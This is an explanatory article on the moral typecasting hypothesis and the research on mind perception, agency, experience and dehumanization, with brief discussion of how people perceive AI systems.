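# Moral typecasting: whether people see moral agents as unable to be moral patients, and what this means for AI

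## Moral agents, moral patients and how people perceive minds

Moral typecasting is the hypothesis that the more people see someone as a doer of good or evil, the less they see that person as someone others can help or harm, and the reverse. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, psychologists then at Harvard, proposed it in *Moral Typecasting* (2009). Other researchers have since asked whether it holds for robots, chatbots and other AI systems. People sometimes blame these systems for accidents and, less often, feel sorry for them.

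The hypothesis uses two old terms from moral philosophy. A moral agent is someone who can do right or wrong, and a moral patient is someone whom others can treat rightly or wrongly. These capacities are called moral agency and moral patiency. In a theft, the thief is the agent and the person robbed is the patient. Gray and Wegner point out that the concept of stealing requires both, because a purse is only lost if nobody is responsible for taking it, and the taker has only acquired something if the taking harms nobody.

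An infant is a moral patient but barely a moral agent. People think it is terrible to hurt a baby, but nobody blames a baby for breaking a vase. A dog is similar. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) gives corporations as an example of the opposite, since people hold them responsible for what they do but grant them few rights. Most adults are both agents and patients, so a thief can also be a victim of theft. Both capacities come in degrees. For example, people hold a ten-year-old more responsible than a toddler but less responsible than the child's parents.

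Which of these roles people give an entity seems to depend on the kind of mind they think it has. Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for attributing mental capacities to an entity, whether or not it has them. The two groups of capacities that matter most are mental agency and experience. Mental agency is the perceived capacity to plan, remember, communicate and exercise self-control. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel, for example, pain, pleasure, fear or hunger.

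Much of the literature uses "agency" for both mental agency and moral agency, which causes confusion. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked about each separately. For mental agency, they asked how far an entity can make plans and control itself. For moral agency, they asked how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Of the AIs in the study, respondents rated Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, highest in mental agency but relatively low in moral agency.

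### What an entity is, what others owe it, and what people see

A man in a persistent vegetative state breathes and sleeps but makes no purposeful movement. Whether he feels anything depends on his brain. What his doctors owe him is a question of ethics, and a survey can measure what his neighbours believe about either. Someone could know the answer to one of these questions without knowing the other two.

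Philosophers discuss the ethical question in terms of moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that an entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Kant thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might make them crueller to human beings, but that reason gives animals no status of their own. Perceived moral status can also differ greatly from actual moral status. The same entry notes that societies have routinely denied moral status to foreigners, racial minorities, women and disabled people, and few philosophers would now say that those people lacked it.

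Moral typecasting is a claim about perception alone. If people who watch a robot injure someone come to think that the robot feels less, they have changed their minds; the robot feels exactly as much or as little as it did before. The same goes for moral standing, in the sense in which many psychologists use the phrase: the degree to which people think an entity's interests deserve protection. (Some philosophers use "moral standing" for moral status itself, so the phrase needs watching.)

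How people perceive minds deserves study in its own right because nobody can inspect another mind directly. Gray, Young and Waytz argue that even self-reports and brain measurements leave some room for doubt, and that people's views of a single mind can vary enormously and even contradict the biological evidence. Views of AI vary very widely. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, review research in which people judged language models to have the same emotional capacity as a rock, and other research in which a majority may have seen real mental states in AI. They add that one person may see a mind in an AI in one setting and deny it in another.

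### The 2007 survey

Before 2007, psychologists generally assumed that people rank minds on a single scale, from a stone at the bottom to a human adult at the top. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, tested this assumption with an online survey about 13 characters. Seven were living human forms: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. The study's appendix, *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), describes Kismet as a "sociable" robot that picks up social signals and responds with its gaze, face, posture and babbling. Respondents were told to draw on their own beliefs about God and the dead woman.

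Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain, hunger, memory or self-control. People who chose the survey on pain, for example, saw the characters in all 78 possible pairs and marked on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of feeling pain. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

From these they calculated each character's average score on each capacity, then looked at which capacities correlated. Hunger and fear, for example, would correlate if the characters rated most capable of hunger were also rated most capable of fear. A principal components analysis, a standard way of reducing many correlated measures to a few, gave two dimensions, which the team named experience and agency. Agency here is the mental agency described above. Experience covered eleven capacities: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness,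 pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

Some capacities mainly follow one dimension, either experience or agency, while others follow both about equally. A loading, which can be read here much like a correlation, shows how closely a capacity follows a dimension. Hunger had a loading of 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and self-control had 0.18 and 0.97. But consciousness had 0.71 and 0.69, and thought had 0.68 and 0.73. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, emphasizes the items that follow both dimensions. He also finds the agency group mixed, since recognizing emotions and remembering things are not obviously matters of agency.

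Respondents rated the baby high in experience and low in agency. They rated adults, including themselves, high in both, and the dead woman high in neither. They gave God much agency and little experience. Kismet also rated higher in agency than in experience, though at a lower level than God. According to Ladak and colleagues, its agency fell between that of the chimpanzee and that of the five-year-old girl, while its experience was about that of the dead woman. The fetus and the man in a vegetative state had little agency and a middling amount of experience, which, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), suggests that people disagree about whether such beings feel anything.

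People have since rated AI much as they rated the robot in the 2007 survey, with more agency than experience. Banks and Li asked passers-by at fairs, shops and a museum about AI in general, using questions adapted from that survey. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience.

Six further surveys in 2007 asked for personal judgments of the same characters, and two of them link the dimensions to morality. One asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the characters, the answers correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Another asked respondents which character it would be more painful to harm if they had to harm one, and those answers correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Gray and colleagues concluded that agency is linked to moral agency, and so to responsibility,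 while experience is linked to moral patiency, and so to rights. The other four judgments (liking a character, wanting to save it, wanting to make it happy, thinking it has a soul) correlated with both dimensions to some degree.

These correlations are striking, but there are reasons to be cautious about them. Each is based on 13 data points, one per character. One of the seven agency capacities was "morality", which the survey explained as telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing, so some of the link between agency and blame was built into the measure. The question about harm measured how painful respondents would find it to harm a character, and people may hate the thought of hurting a family dog because they are fond of dogs. The respondents were mostly white and Christian, with an average age of 30, and had come to a psychology website on their own.

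### Why two dimensions leave the trade-off open

The 2007 result could naturally be read as evidence against moral typecasting. If experience and agency are separate dimensions, and adults score high on both, it seems that people can see a lot of one in someone without seeing less of the other.

Two separate quantities can rise together across a group and still trade off within one member of it. Across a city, spending on rent and spending on food both tend to rise with income, but within one household on a fixed income, more rent means less food. The 2007 survey compared entities as different as a frog, a dead woman and God, whose perceived minds differ enormously in overall size. It could not show how perceptions of a single person change when an observer learns that this person has done something cruel or kind, which is where the typecasting hypothesis applies.

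The statistics do not settle the matter either. The method that the team used to position the two dimensions, called varimax rotation, keeps them at right angles, so the absence of a correlation between them was a condition of the analysis and could not be a discovery. Gray and Wegner make a related point: the result shows that the two qualities are separable, and separable qualities need not be independent. They add that one can turn the axes by 45 degrees without disturbing the data, much as one can describe a map by north-east and north-west in place of north and east. Writing E for experience and A for agency, the new axes are

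G = (E + A)/√2 and D = (A − E)/√2.

G is how much mind people see overall. D is how far they see that mind as leaning towards agency or towards experience, so on D more of one means less of the other.

The 2007 data are compatible with typecasting but offer it little support, because D sets agency against experience by definition and any data could be redrawn this way. The relative size of the two axes is more informative. The published loadings imply that G accounts for about 88 percent of the variation and D for about 8 percent. (The paper gives these same percentages for experience and agency, evidently because the team calculated them before rotating the axes; after rotation, the two dimensions share the variation almost equally.) Experience and agency therefore mostly rise and fall together across very different beings. If people do trade one off against the other, experiments are needed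 to detect that effect on top of this much larger tendency.

Later studies have disagreed about whether people perceive minds along two dimensions. *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022) found a single dimension, which explained 80 to 85 percent of the variation in its data and looks a lot like G. *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) found three. Malle usually found three too, but found five when he asked which capacities people would want a robot to have. Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. Weisman and colleagues found the two familiar dimensions when participants compared characters, but found body, heart and mind when each participant rated a character on many capacities. Culture may also explain some of it. *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* (Willard and McNamara,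 2019) reproduced the two dimensions in the United States and Canada but found a third, concerning social relationships, in Fiji.

Researchers have taken four views of how perceived moral agency and perceived moral patiency are related. The typecasting view is that the more people see of one, the less they see of the other, so heroes and villains both seem less sensitive to pain and victims seem less blameworthy. Gray and Wegner supported this view with a series of experiments in 2009. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* (Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza, 2016) contrasts it with a dehumanization view, in which people deny wrongdoers human capacities such as reason and self-control, and so also see them as having less mental agency. A third group objects that morality does not reduce to one agent acting on one patient, so a theory built on that pair can cover only part of moral judgment.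 The fourth view is that the more mind people see in an entity, the more moral agency and moral patiency they grant it. This view draws on evidence such as the 2025 ratings of real AI systems by Ladak and colleagues.

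## The case that people trade agency off against patiency

Gray and Wegner start from the structure of a single moral act and draw a conclusion about how people see each other in general. They hold that every moral act needs a patient as well as an agent, just as theft needs a victim as well as a thief. The patient may be only potential or hard to spot, as when someone breaks a rule or is silently grateful. Critics reject this premise, but readers can follow the rest of the argument without settling that dispute.

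A moral act runs only one way, from the agent to the patient, just as one dog dominates another without being dominated in return. If Ann robs Bob, Bob does not rob Ann in the same act, and nobody is both robber and victim. Gray and colleagues (2012) give the example of a thief who robs himself, who has only taken money out of his own wallet. They suggest that even in suicide, where one person seems to fill both roles, people find a second party, either the family left behind or whoever drove the person to it.

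The last step in the argument is that people carry the role over from the act to the person. People understand each other partly through mental templates of relationships, which they use to fill in what they have not seen. On this account, someone who has watched Ann rob Bob will go on seeing Ann as a person who does things to others and Bob as a person to whom things happen, even when the two are miles apart. The word "typecasting" comes from Hollywood, and Gray and colleagues illustrate it with Leonard Nimoy, who played the coldly rational Spock in *Star Trek*. Audiences assumed that Nimoy was rational too, and had trouble seeing him as anyone but Spock.

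The argument depends on this last step, because nobody would fill both roles in one act even if people never typecast anyone. Nobody plays both white and black in a game of chess, but we don't conclude that someone who played white yesterday must be bad at playing black. Experiments are needed to find out whether people draw that kind of conclusion about moral roles.

Gray and Wegner predict that people trade agency off against patiency within a single person, so a hero or villain should seem less sensitive to both pleasure and pain, and a victim should seem less blameworthy. They also predict that seeing one person as an agent should make anyone else present look more like a patient, and so more sensitive. Seeing one person as a patient should likewise make others present look more like agents, and so more capable of earning blame or praise.

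Both predictions are supposed to hold for good and evil alike, so the hypothesis goes beyond the observation that people have little sympathy for murderers. It predicts that Hitler and Mother Teresa will both seem insensitive to pain, whereas dislike would explain this only for Hitler.

The two papers differ on how strict the trade-off is. In 2009, Gray and Wegner left open whether moral agency and moral patiency are opposite ends of one scale or separate categories, and suggested treating them as distinct dimensions that overlap. The 2012 paper compares people to Necker cubes, line drawings of a cube that seem to face one way or the other but never both at once. The experiments below can support only the milder 2009 version, because they measure small differences of degree.

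Some older findings fit the hypothesis. People help victims of circumstance more readily than those who brought their troubles on themselves. They hold sick people less responsible for what they do. When they judge a child's misdeed, they give more weight to the damage than to what the child intended. But each finding has other possible explanations. For example, a sick person may really be less able to meet obligations.

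### Children, disabled adults and public figures

The 2009 paper reports seven numbered studies, some in several parts. They took place on and near a university campus, in dining halls, shopping centres and train stations, and most used a short questionnaire about an invented incident.

In Study 1a, 69 people saw pictures in which Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cuts Roger's leg. Sam was an adult and Roger a child in one version, and the roles were reversed in the other. On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated Sam's responsibility at 5.29 when he was the adult and 3.86 when he was the child. They also thought the adult had acted more intentionally. They rated Roger's pain at 4.63 when he was the adult and 5.76 when he was the child. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a replication project, reports these averages and found the same pattern among 8,002 people.

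Typecasting predicts this, but almost anyone would predict it too. People may believe, for reasons unrelated to moral roles, that children understand less and feel more pain. Participants also rated one character's responsibility and the other's pain, so they never judged both qualities in the same character.

Study 1b removed the second problem. Sixty people read about either Matthew, a grown man with a severe intellectual disability, or Chris, a man in his twenties with many happy and sad memories who thinks of himself as a decent guy. In both versions, the man did two bad things on a mafia boss's orders (killing a man and stealing a painting) and two good things on a police sergeant's orders (defusing a bomb and rescuing hostages). Participants rated how responsible he was for each act and how intentional it was, then how much they agreed that he could experience pain and pleasure.

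Matthew scored lower than Chris for moral agency (4.25 against 5.54) and higher for pain and pleasure (5.83 against 4.28). These differences didn't depend on whether the deeds were good or bad, or whether the feeling was pain or pleasure. So people gave Matthew less blame for the killing and less praise for the rescue, and expected him to feel more pain and more pleasure.

Chris's rating of 4.28 is oddly low for an ordinary healthy man in his twenties, barely above the middle of a scale that runs from 1 to 7. People at a train station probably didn't seriously doubt that he can feel pain. They may have thought the question was about how sensitive he is compared with others, or how much feeling matters to who he is. If so, the gap between the two men is real but is weaker evidence of what people think either man can literally feel.

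Children and disabled adults have less moral agency than most people. Study 2 extended the range to people with exceptionally high moral agency. Thirty-eight participants judged 14 people: three admired figures (Mother Teresa, the Dalai Lama and Martin Luther King Jr.), three notorious ones (Hitler, Osama bin Laden and the serial killer Ted Bundy), three likely victims (an orphan, a victim of date rape and a man with Down's syndrome) and five others. The last group included a network administrator and a high school teacher, along with two celebrities, Britney Spears and Prince Harry, so that fame alone could not produce the result.

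Participants imagined each person stepping barefoot on a piece of glass, and circled one of a row of cartoon faces to show how much it would hurt. They also rated how much blame or praise the person deserved for their actions in life, from 1 for extreme blame to 7 for extreme praise. If x is that rating, the measure of moral agency was

|x − 4|,

the distance from the neutral midpoint. Hitler at 1 and Mother Teresa at 7 would both get the maximum of 3.

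Across the 14 people, the correlation between this measure and pain was −0.67. Those judged to deserve more blame or praise were expected to feel less pain from the glass. The correlation was −0.64 without the villains and −0.66 without the saints, so neither group alone accounted for it. In a further study, participants guessed how long each person could keep a hand in ice water, and they expected those who deserved more blame or praise to last longer. The correlation between deserved blame or praise and sensitivity, as calculated from these guesses, was −0.78.

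These correlations are large, but they are based on only 14 hand-picked people, whom participants already knew a lot about. King went to jail repeatedly for his cause, and the Dalai Lama has spent most of his life in exile. Participants might think of both men as hardened because of their biographies, regardless of how they see moral agents in general.

The ice water question is also ambiguous. How long someone can keep a hand in ice water depends on how much it hurts and on how much pain they can tolerate. A person who thinks the Dalai Lama feels the cold as sharply as anyone but bears it better would give the same answer as a person who thinks he hardly feels it, though only the second thinks he is less sensitive to pain. Several of the later results have the same ambiguity.

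### Changing one quality and measuring the other

Gray and Wegner tested whether one judgment affects the other by describing two men, Michael and Jeffrey, who differed in only one respect. Participants compared them on a scale from 1 ("definitely Michael") to 7 ("definitely Jeffrey"), with 4 meaning "can't decide". Gray and Wegner chose this side-by-side method because it picks up small effects, though they had some doubts about it.

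In Study 3a, Michael and Jeffrey steal a car together. Michael is genetically sensitive to pain, and Jeffrey is genetically less sensitive. When 78 participants were asked who should be held more responsible, they leaned towards Jeffrey, with an average rating of 4.41, although nothing in the story suggests that he did more of the stealing.

Studies 3b and 3c went in the other direction, varying moral agency and measuring how much pain participants thought each person felt. In 3b, Michael and Jeffrey work for an environmentally friendly company whose new chief executive wants to scrap its green policies. Jeffrey walks out of a meeting in protest, and Michael follows him. The 50 participants gave Jeffrey much more praise (6.28). Later, someone spills scalding coffee on both men. Participants thought Michael felt more pain (3.16).

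In 3c, the same two men push for polluting policies to raise profits. Jeffrey takes the lead and fires an employee who disagrees, while Michael supports him. Here 42 participants blamed Jeffrey more (5.24) and again thought that the coffee hurt Michael more, though only slightly (3.64). (A table in the paper gives a somewhat larger shift, but the number in the text is the one that fits the statistical test.)

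These studies are better evidence than the correlations because participants couldn't draw on knowledge of the characters' lives, and the stories gave no medical reason for coffee to hurt one man more. But the effects are small. An average of 3.64 is about a third of a point from "can't decide". It could arise if some participants had a moderate preference and the rest were indifferent, even if none of them thought Jeffrey was incapable of suffering.

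Study 5 bears most directly on the step from one act to the whole person. Michael and Jeffrey are competing for a promotion. Jeffrey hides a vial of cocaine in Michael's desk, and Michael loses his job. Afterwards, in unrelated incidents, each man short-changes a waitress, and each trips and scrapes his hands. The 101 participants thought that Jeffrey deserved more blame for cheating the waitress and that Michael felt more pain from the fall. Both averages were about a quarter of a point from the middle of the scale. (The printed averages would point the other way on the scale that the earlier studies used, so the questionnaire presumably listed the names in the opposite order.)

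Jeffrey's history can explain the extra blame without typecasting. He has already framed a colleague, and people judge a second offence more harshly than a first. The scraped hands are better evidence for typecasting, because having planted cocaine is no reason to think Jeffrey would feel less pain. But participants had just read about Michael losing his job through no fault of his own, and may have felt that another misfortune would hurt him more.

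### Moral agency or strength

Perhaps anyone who seems powerful also seems insensitive to pain, regardless of whether they have done anything good or bad. That would be a simpler explanation for most of these results. Adults are stronger than children. Jeffrey leads and Michael follows, and leaders seem tougher than followers. Hitler and Mother Teresa were both formidable people.

If that were right, "moral" would be the wrong word for the effect. A powerful person or machine would seem unfeeling even before doing anything that deserves blame or praise, and a weak one could do something terrible without seeming any less sensitive. Studies 4a and 4b were designed to separate the two explanations.

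In Study 4a, Jeffrey talks Michael into either leaving a restaurant without paying or booking a particular set of flights for a business trip. Participants thought Jeffrey had acted more intentionally than Michael, to about the same degree in both versions (5.51 for the restaurant and 5.30 for the flights). Both men then trip and scrape their hands. Participants thought Michael felt more pain than Jeffrey in the restaurant version (3.47) but saw no difference in the flights version (4.09).

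This is a neat comparison because taking the initiative should make Jeffrey look equally strong in both versions, but he seemed less sensitive only when he had taken the initiative in something wrong. The evidence is thin, though, because the two versions had 103 participants in total and the difference between them only narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study supports the claim about moral agency for petty wrongdoing, but it doesn't test the claim for good deeds, since no version had Jeffrey lead Michael into something good.

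Study 4b set strength and moral agency against each other. Michael is now the head of a large software company who worked his way up from the mail room. Jeffrey works in a nursing home and is secretly a psychopath who enjoys hurting people and especially animals. Thirty participants rated Michael as more powerful, determined, daring and dominant, and Jeffrey as more capable of evil. Another 35 read that both men are out walking one night when a murderer is on the loose, and guessed which was more likely to be the victim. They picked Michael, with an average of 2.77, though they should have picked Jeffrey if strength protects people from looking like victims.

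The question about the murderer also measures how suitable a target each man seems. A man who enjoys hurting people might be dangerous to attack, whatever his job, and a rich executive might be an attractive target. Participants could have picked Michael for either reason without thinking that he was more capable of being wronged or would feel more pain. Study 4a is therefore the better test, even though its result is weaker.

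Neither study covers the other direction of the trade-off. When participants held the pain-resistant Jeffrey more responsible for stealing the car, they may have imagined a tough man who talked his friend into it. No version of the experiment described Jeffrey as resistant to pain but timid. Gray and Wegner say it would be surprising if judgments of moral agency and patiency had nothing to do with strength.

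### The person in the next seat

Study 6 tested the prediction about the other party. In its story, the main character, David, a high school science teacher, shares a train cabin with Alex, who is either a decorated Red Cross pilot or an eleven-year-old boy on his way to an orphanage. Terrorists board the train and torture everyone until the passengers revolt and overpower them. The 76 participants rated, on four-point scales, how much torture David and Alex could each withstand and how responsible each was for the revolt.

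The description of David, a teacher, never changed, but people rated him as more responsible and less sensitive to torture when he appeared next to the frightened orphan than when he appeared next to the heroic pilot. His average rating for responsibility was 2.46 next to the orphan and 2.07 next to the pilot. His sensitivity to torture, calculated by reversing the ratings of how much he could withstand, was 1.54 next to the orphan and 2.07 next to the pilot.

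Gray and Wegner call this a "phantom dyad", because David and Alex never do anything to each other. In the 2012 paper, the idea that people supply a missing agent or patient became a separate claim, dyadic completion.

But ordinary contrast could produce the same results, since a teacher looks tough next to a child and soft next to a war medic. Someone also had to start the revolt, and David is the obvious candidate if the only other named passenger is an eleven-year-old orphan. Showing that moral roles matter here would require a comparison character who was just as tough as the pilot but had never helped or harmed anyone, such as a champion weightlifter. Study 4a includes a comparison of that kind, but Study 6 does not.

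### Why the good get more pain

All of these measures concern what people think someone feels, suffers or deserves credit for, not how they would treat that person. Study 7 came closer to measuring treatment, using an imaginary drug called Salinex.

Half of the participants read that Salinex causes pain, and half that it causes pleasure. One tablet has a slight effect and four have an intense one, and the effect wears off within minutes. Participants saw two people at a time and had to divide three tablets between them. The 21 pairs were drawn from seven people: the Dalai Lama, Mother Teresa, a teacher, a radiology technician, an orphan, a victim of date rape, and Ted Bundy.

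Bundy got the most pain, followed by the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa, then the teacher and the technician, and then the two victims. The order was reversed for pleasure. Gray and Wegner found a much larger difference between the two admired figures and the two ordinary people for pleasure than for pain. One participant explained the choice for the Dalai Lama: "With all he's done, I figure he can take the pain." Some participants laughed nervously as they handed out the tablets.

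This is the result that conflicts most sharply with the just-world hypothesis, the idea that people see others as getting what they deserve and deserving what they get. Under that hypothesis, people should give Mother Teresa less pain than a technician they know nothing about, because of her good works, but they gave her more. Bundy's share can't help decide between the two theories because both predict that he would be given more pain. He is the person who most deserves it and, according to typecasting, one of those who feel it least.

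Two of the earlier results support the same conclusion. If people wanted to see justice done, participants should have expected the polluting boss to suffer more from the coffee than his follower, and the murderer to be more likely to find the psychopath than the executive. In both cases they chose the less guilty man. Gray and Wegner concede, however, that just-world theory mainly concerns people to whom something good or bad has happened, and hardly covers how people see those who do good or evil. The results therefore count only against a natural extension of the theory.

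Participants might have given the Dalai Lama the pain for other reasons. The instructions reminded them that some people are more sensitive than others, which invited them to hand out tablets on that basis. Gray and Wegner acknowledge that they designed the study to draw attention to sensitivity, and that people might not think about it unprompted. The Dalai Lama, a monk, and Mother Teresa, a nun, are also famous for giving up worldly pleasures, so participants may have thought that they would turn down the pleasure and volunteer for the pain. A secular hero, such as a firefighter or civil rights lawyer who likes good food, would make a better test.

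Typecasting and just-world theory also disagree about victims. If people deserve what they get, someone who suffers must have done something to deserve it, and many experiments have found that people blame victims. Typecasting instead predicts that victims will escape blame. Gray and colleagues try to reconcile the two by looking at who does the blaming. In many of the experiments, participants felt uncomfortable or were partly to blame for the suffering themselves. In one, participants blamed the victim only when they themselves were responsible for the suffering. In later work by Gray and Wegner, victims received less blame than do-gooders or average people, and presenting yourself as a victim was a better way to avoid blame than presenting yourself as a hero.

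This trade-off would explain why a defendant might tell the jury about his miserable childhood, which encourages them to see him as a patient. Listing his charitable work would instead remind them that he is an agent, who can be blamed as well as praised.

### Doctors

Researchers have since used the hypothesis to explain how people see particular groups. Doctors are an obvious case because they help others for a living. Goranson, Sheeran and colleagues (2020), in *Doctors are seen as Godlike*, note that US law lets trainee doctors work 24 hours in a row but stops truck drivers after 14. They suggest that the public may put up with this because it doesn't think of doctors as getting tired.

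They asked 681 Americans, chosen to resemble the US population, to rank 12 individuals on eight capacities. Four were capacities for mental agency (thinking, planning, remembering and self-control) and four were capacities for experience (pain, fear, hunger and embarrassment). The table shows the average position of each group, where a higher number means more of the capacity. The average across all 12 individuals is 5.5 in each column.

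| Group | Mental agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| God | 7.72 | 2.05 |
| Doctors | 7.68 | 4.97 |
| Nurse | 6.76 | 5.48 |
| Other workers | 5.52 | 5.90 |
| Patients | 4.07 | 6.89 |
| Ten-year-old girl | 3.67 | 8.32 |
| Person in a vegetative state | 1.54 | 2.76 |

People rated doctors as high as God on mental agency, but lower than every other conscious human on experience. Except for the person in a vegetative state, who was rated low on both, each group rated higher on mental agency was rated lower on experience.

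The pattern is striking, but rankings exaggerate small differences. A participant who thinks a neurosurgeon and a bank teller feel pain equally still has to put one above the other. The study also measured mental agency, not how much blame or praise a doctor could earn. In the 2009 experiments, moral agency made people seem less sensitive, but agency in general did not. The rankings would look much the same if they reflected how clever and composed doctors seem rather than the good they do.

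In a second study, 451 people compared the average doctor with the average working professional on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no difference. They thought doctors were more moral (3.67), better at working through tiredness, hunger or a migraine (3.27), and better at things outside work, such as resisting dessert or getting over a cold (3.22). But they also thought doctors were more emotionally exhausted (3.62).

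That last answer, that doctors feel more exhaustion, fits badly with the idea that people see doctors as unfeeling. Participants may just have thought that the job is harder. Taken with the other answers, though, it suggests that they saw doctors as people who suffer and carry on. The ice water question left it unclear whether participants had this kind of coping in mind or thought that doctors feel less. The two beliefs might have much the same effect on doctors' working hours, but Goranson and colleagues did not test whether either leads to longer shifts or to burnout.

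### Men and women

Reynolds, Howard and colleagues (2020), in *Man up and take it*, predicted that people would more easily see women as victims and men as perpetrators. Participants who read about someone being harmed tended to assume that the person was a woman, especially if the text used the word "victim". They saw a woman who complained of harassment at work as more of a victim than a man who made the same complaint. They also wanted harsher punishments for male perpetrators than for female ones.

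One of their studies used animated triangles, which have no gender. According to *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm* (Graso and Reynolds, 2024), participants were more likely to call a triangle female the more they saw it as the victim of an encounter, and more likely to call it male the more they saw it as the perpetrator.

Typecasting is only one possible reason for this. Graso and Reynolds also consider evolution, cultural change and base rates, meaning how often men and women commit or suffer harm. Men commit most physical violence, so a person who assumes that an unknown attacker is a man may just be relying on base rates. Base rates don't explain assumptions about victims as well. Men are also the more frequent victims of physical violence, mostly by other men, so someone relying only on the statistics on violence should picture a male victim too. People tend to picture a woman,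 which is better evidence for some kind of typecasting than their picturing a male attacker. But they may have been thinking of sexual violence, or of how badly a woman is likely to fare in a fight with a man.

This work is also in tension with the original theory. Graso and Reynolds explain that people associate men with power and status, that these traits suggest agency, and that men are therefore harder to see as victims. But power and status are forms of general agency, which had no effect on perceived pain in Study 4a, and participants in Study 4b picked the powerful executive as the likely victim. If stereotypes about power are enough to make men seem less vulnerable, the claim that only moral agency matters is too strong. Otherwise, the gender bias must come from something more specific, such as an association between men and violence.

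Grigoreva and Tasimi (2025), in *Children's gendered expectations of moral parties*, asked 177 American children aged five to ten whether boys or girls had done various good and bad things, and to whom. Boys and girls of all ages expected the wrongdoers to be boys. They expected the victims to be their own gender, so the boys gave boys both roles. If seeing boys as wrongdoers made them harder to see as victims, all the children should have expected the victims to be girls. The boys may, however, have pictured a different boy in each role.

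## The case that wrongdoers are denied agency as well

Psychologists who study dehumanization think that remarks such as calling a murderer an animal reflect how people really see offenders. In their view, people who hear of a cruel act infer that the offender lacks reason and self-control, so they see him as having less agency and also feel less sympathy for him.

Much of this work follows the psychologist Nick Haslam in dividing human qualities into two groups. The first group (reason, civility, refinement and self-restraint) sets people apart from animals and overlaps with mental agency. The second (warmth, emotion and depth) sets people apart from machines and overlaps with experience. In *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013) found that people who judge criminals tend to deny them both groups of qualities at once.

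In one of their studies, 120 Americans read about a fraudster, a violent criminal or a child molester. They dehumanized the child molester most and the fraudster least. The amount of harm doesn't seem to explain this by itself, because in another study, of violent crimes, 156 Americans dehumanized a killer no more than a man who had only threatened people.

Participants could give an offender a high score on this measure of dehumanization without doubting his humanity. Two of its eight statements describe the offender as refined and cultured, and as responsive and warm. Most people would disagree with both statements about a man who attacks strangers with a knife, and could still consider him entirely human.

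Khamitov and colleagues consider two reasons why people might deny agency to wrongdoers. People may infer a lack of agency from the act, reasoning that only an irrational or impulsive person would behave that way. Or they may want to punish the offender and feel less guilty about it if they see him as less than human, which psychologists call moral disengagement.

### John the mugger

Khamitov and colleagues take typecasting to predict that people will see a wrongdoer as having as much agency as a benefactor, and more than someone who has done nothing remarkable. The dehumanization view predicts that the wrongdoer will have the least agency of the three. The researchers tested these predictions in six online studies of American adults.

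In Study 1, 60 people read about John, who is 23 and about six feet tall, with brown hair and blue eyes. One group read that he has taken to crime. He spends his nights mugging people, often takes everything they have and leaves them injured, and regularly cheats on his girlfriend. Another group read that he has taken to giving to charity, spends his nights providing people with food and shelter, and is very loyal to his girlfriend. The rest read only that he works in retail. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John seemed capable of:

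- making plans and working towards a goal
- trying to do the right thing and telling right from wrong
- remembering things
- understanding how others are feeling
- exercising self-restraint over desires, emotions or impulses
- thought
- conveying thoughts or feelings to others.

On the seven agency capacities from the 2007 survey, participants gave the charitable John an average of 5.95, the shop worker 5.06 and the mugger 3.35. The mugger scored lowest by a wide margin, as the dehumanization view predicts.

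Three of the seven items (doing the right thing, understanding how others feel, and self-restraint) come close to measuring whether people think John is a good man. People are bound to rate a mugger low on these, whatever they think of his intelligence. When Khamitov and colleagues analysed the ratings from a later study, these three items grouped with the statements about dehumanization, while planning, thought and memory formed a separate group.

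But these three items probably can't account for the whole result. The mugger scored 1.71 points below the shop worker, averaged over seven items. If only three of the items had changed, each would have had to fall by

1.71 × 7/3 ≈ 4.0 points,

which would take them from around 5 to the very bottom of the scale. So participants must have marked the mugger down on some of the other items too, such as planning or memory. It is hard to believe that they thought muggers are forgetful. They may have given him low marks for everything because they disliked him.

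### Dislike, companies and degrees of harm

Khamitov and colleagues tried to rule out dislike as the explanation in two ways. In Study 2a, John is a taxi driver in Miami who, depending on the version, spends his evenings torturing stray cats and dogs, delivering food to the needy, or practising the guitar. The 96 participants also rated how much they liked him. They still attributed the least mental agency to the torturer after a statistical adjustment for liking. However, ratings of how harmful and how likeable John was correlated at −0.90, which is too strong for any adjustment to separate the two reliably.

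The same study also measured agency a second way, using traits such as tenacious, willful and energetic. After the adjustment, the torturer scored clearly below the man who delivers food on these traits, but the difference between him and the guitarist was not statistically significant. The evidence that people deny wrongdoers drive and energy is therefore weaker than the evidence that they deny them reason and self-control.

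Study 2b used three versions of a story about David, a vegetarian, to try to separate harm from likeability. In the harmful version, he enjoys it when meat-eaters suffer and sneaks extra-spicy hot sauce into their hamburgers, but his friends enjoy his wit. In the benevolent version, he volunteers at an animal shelter but annoys his friends by trying to change what they eat. In the neutral version, he sells perfume and is as witty as in the harmful version.

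Despite the prankster's wit, participants liked him even less (2.58) than the annoying volunteer (3.76). They liked the perfume seller (5.32) much more than the volunteer, but gave these two harmless men similar amounts of agency. This suggests that dislike alone does little to lower perceived agency, at least when it is this mild.

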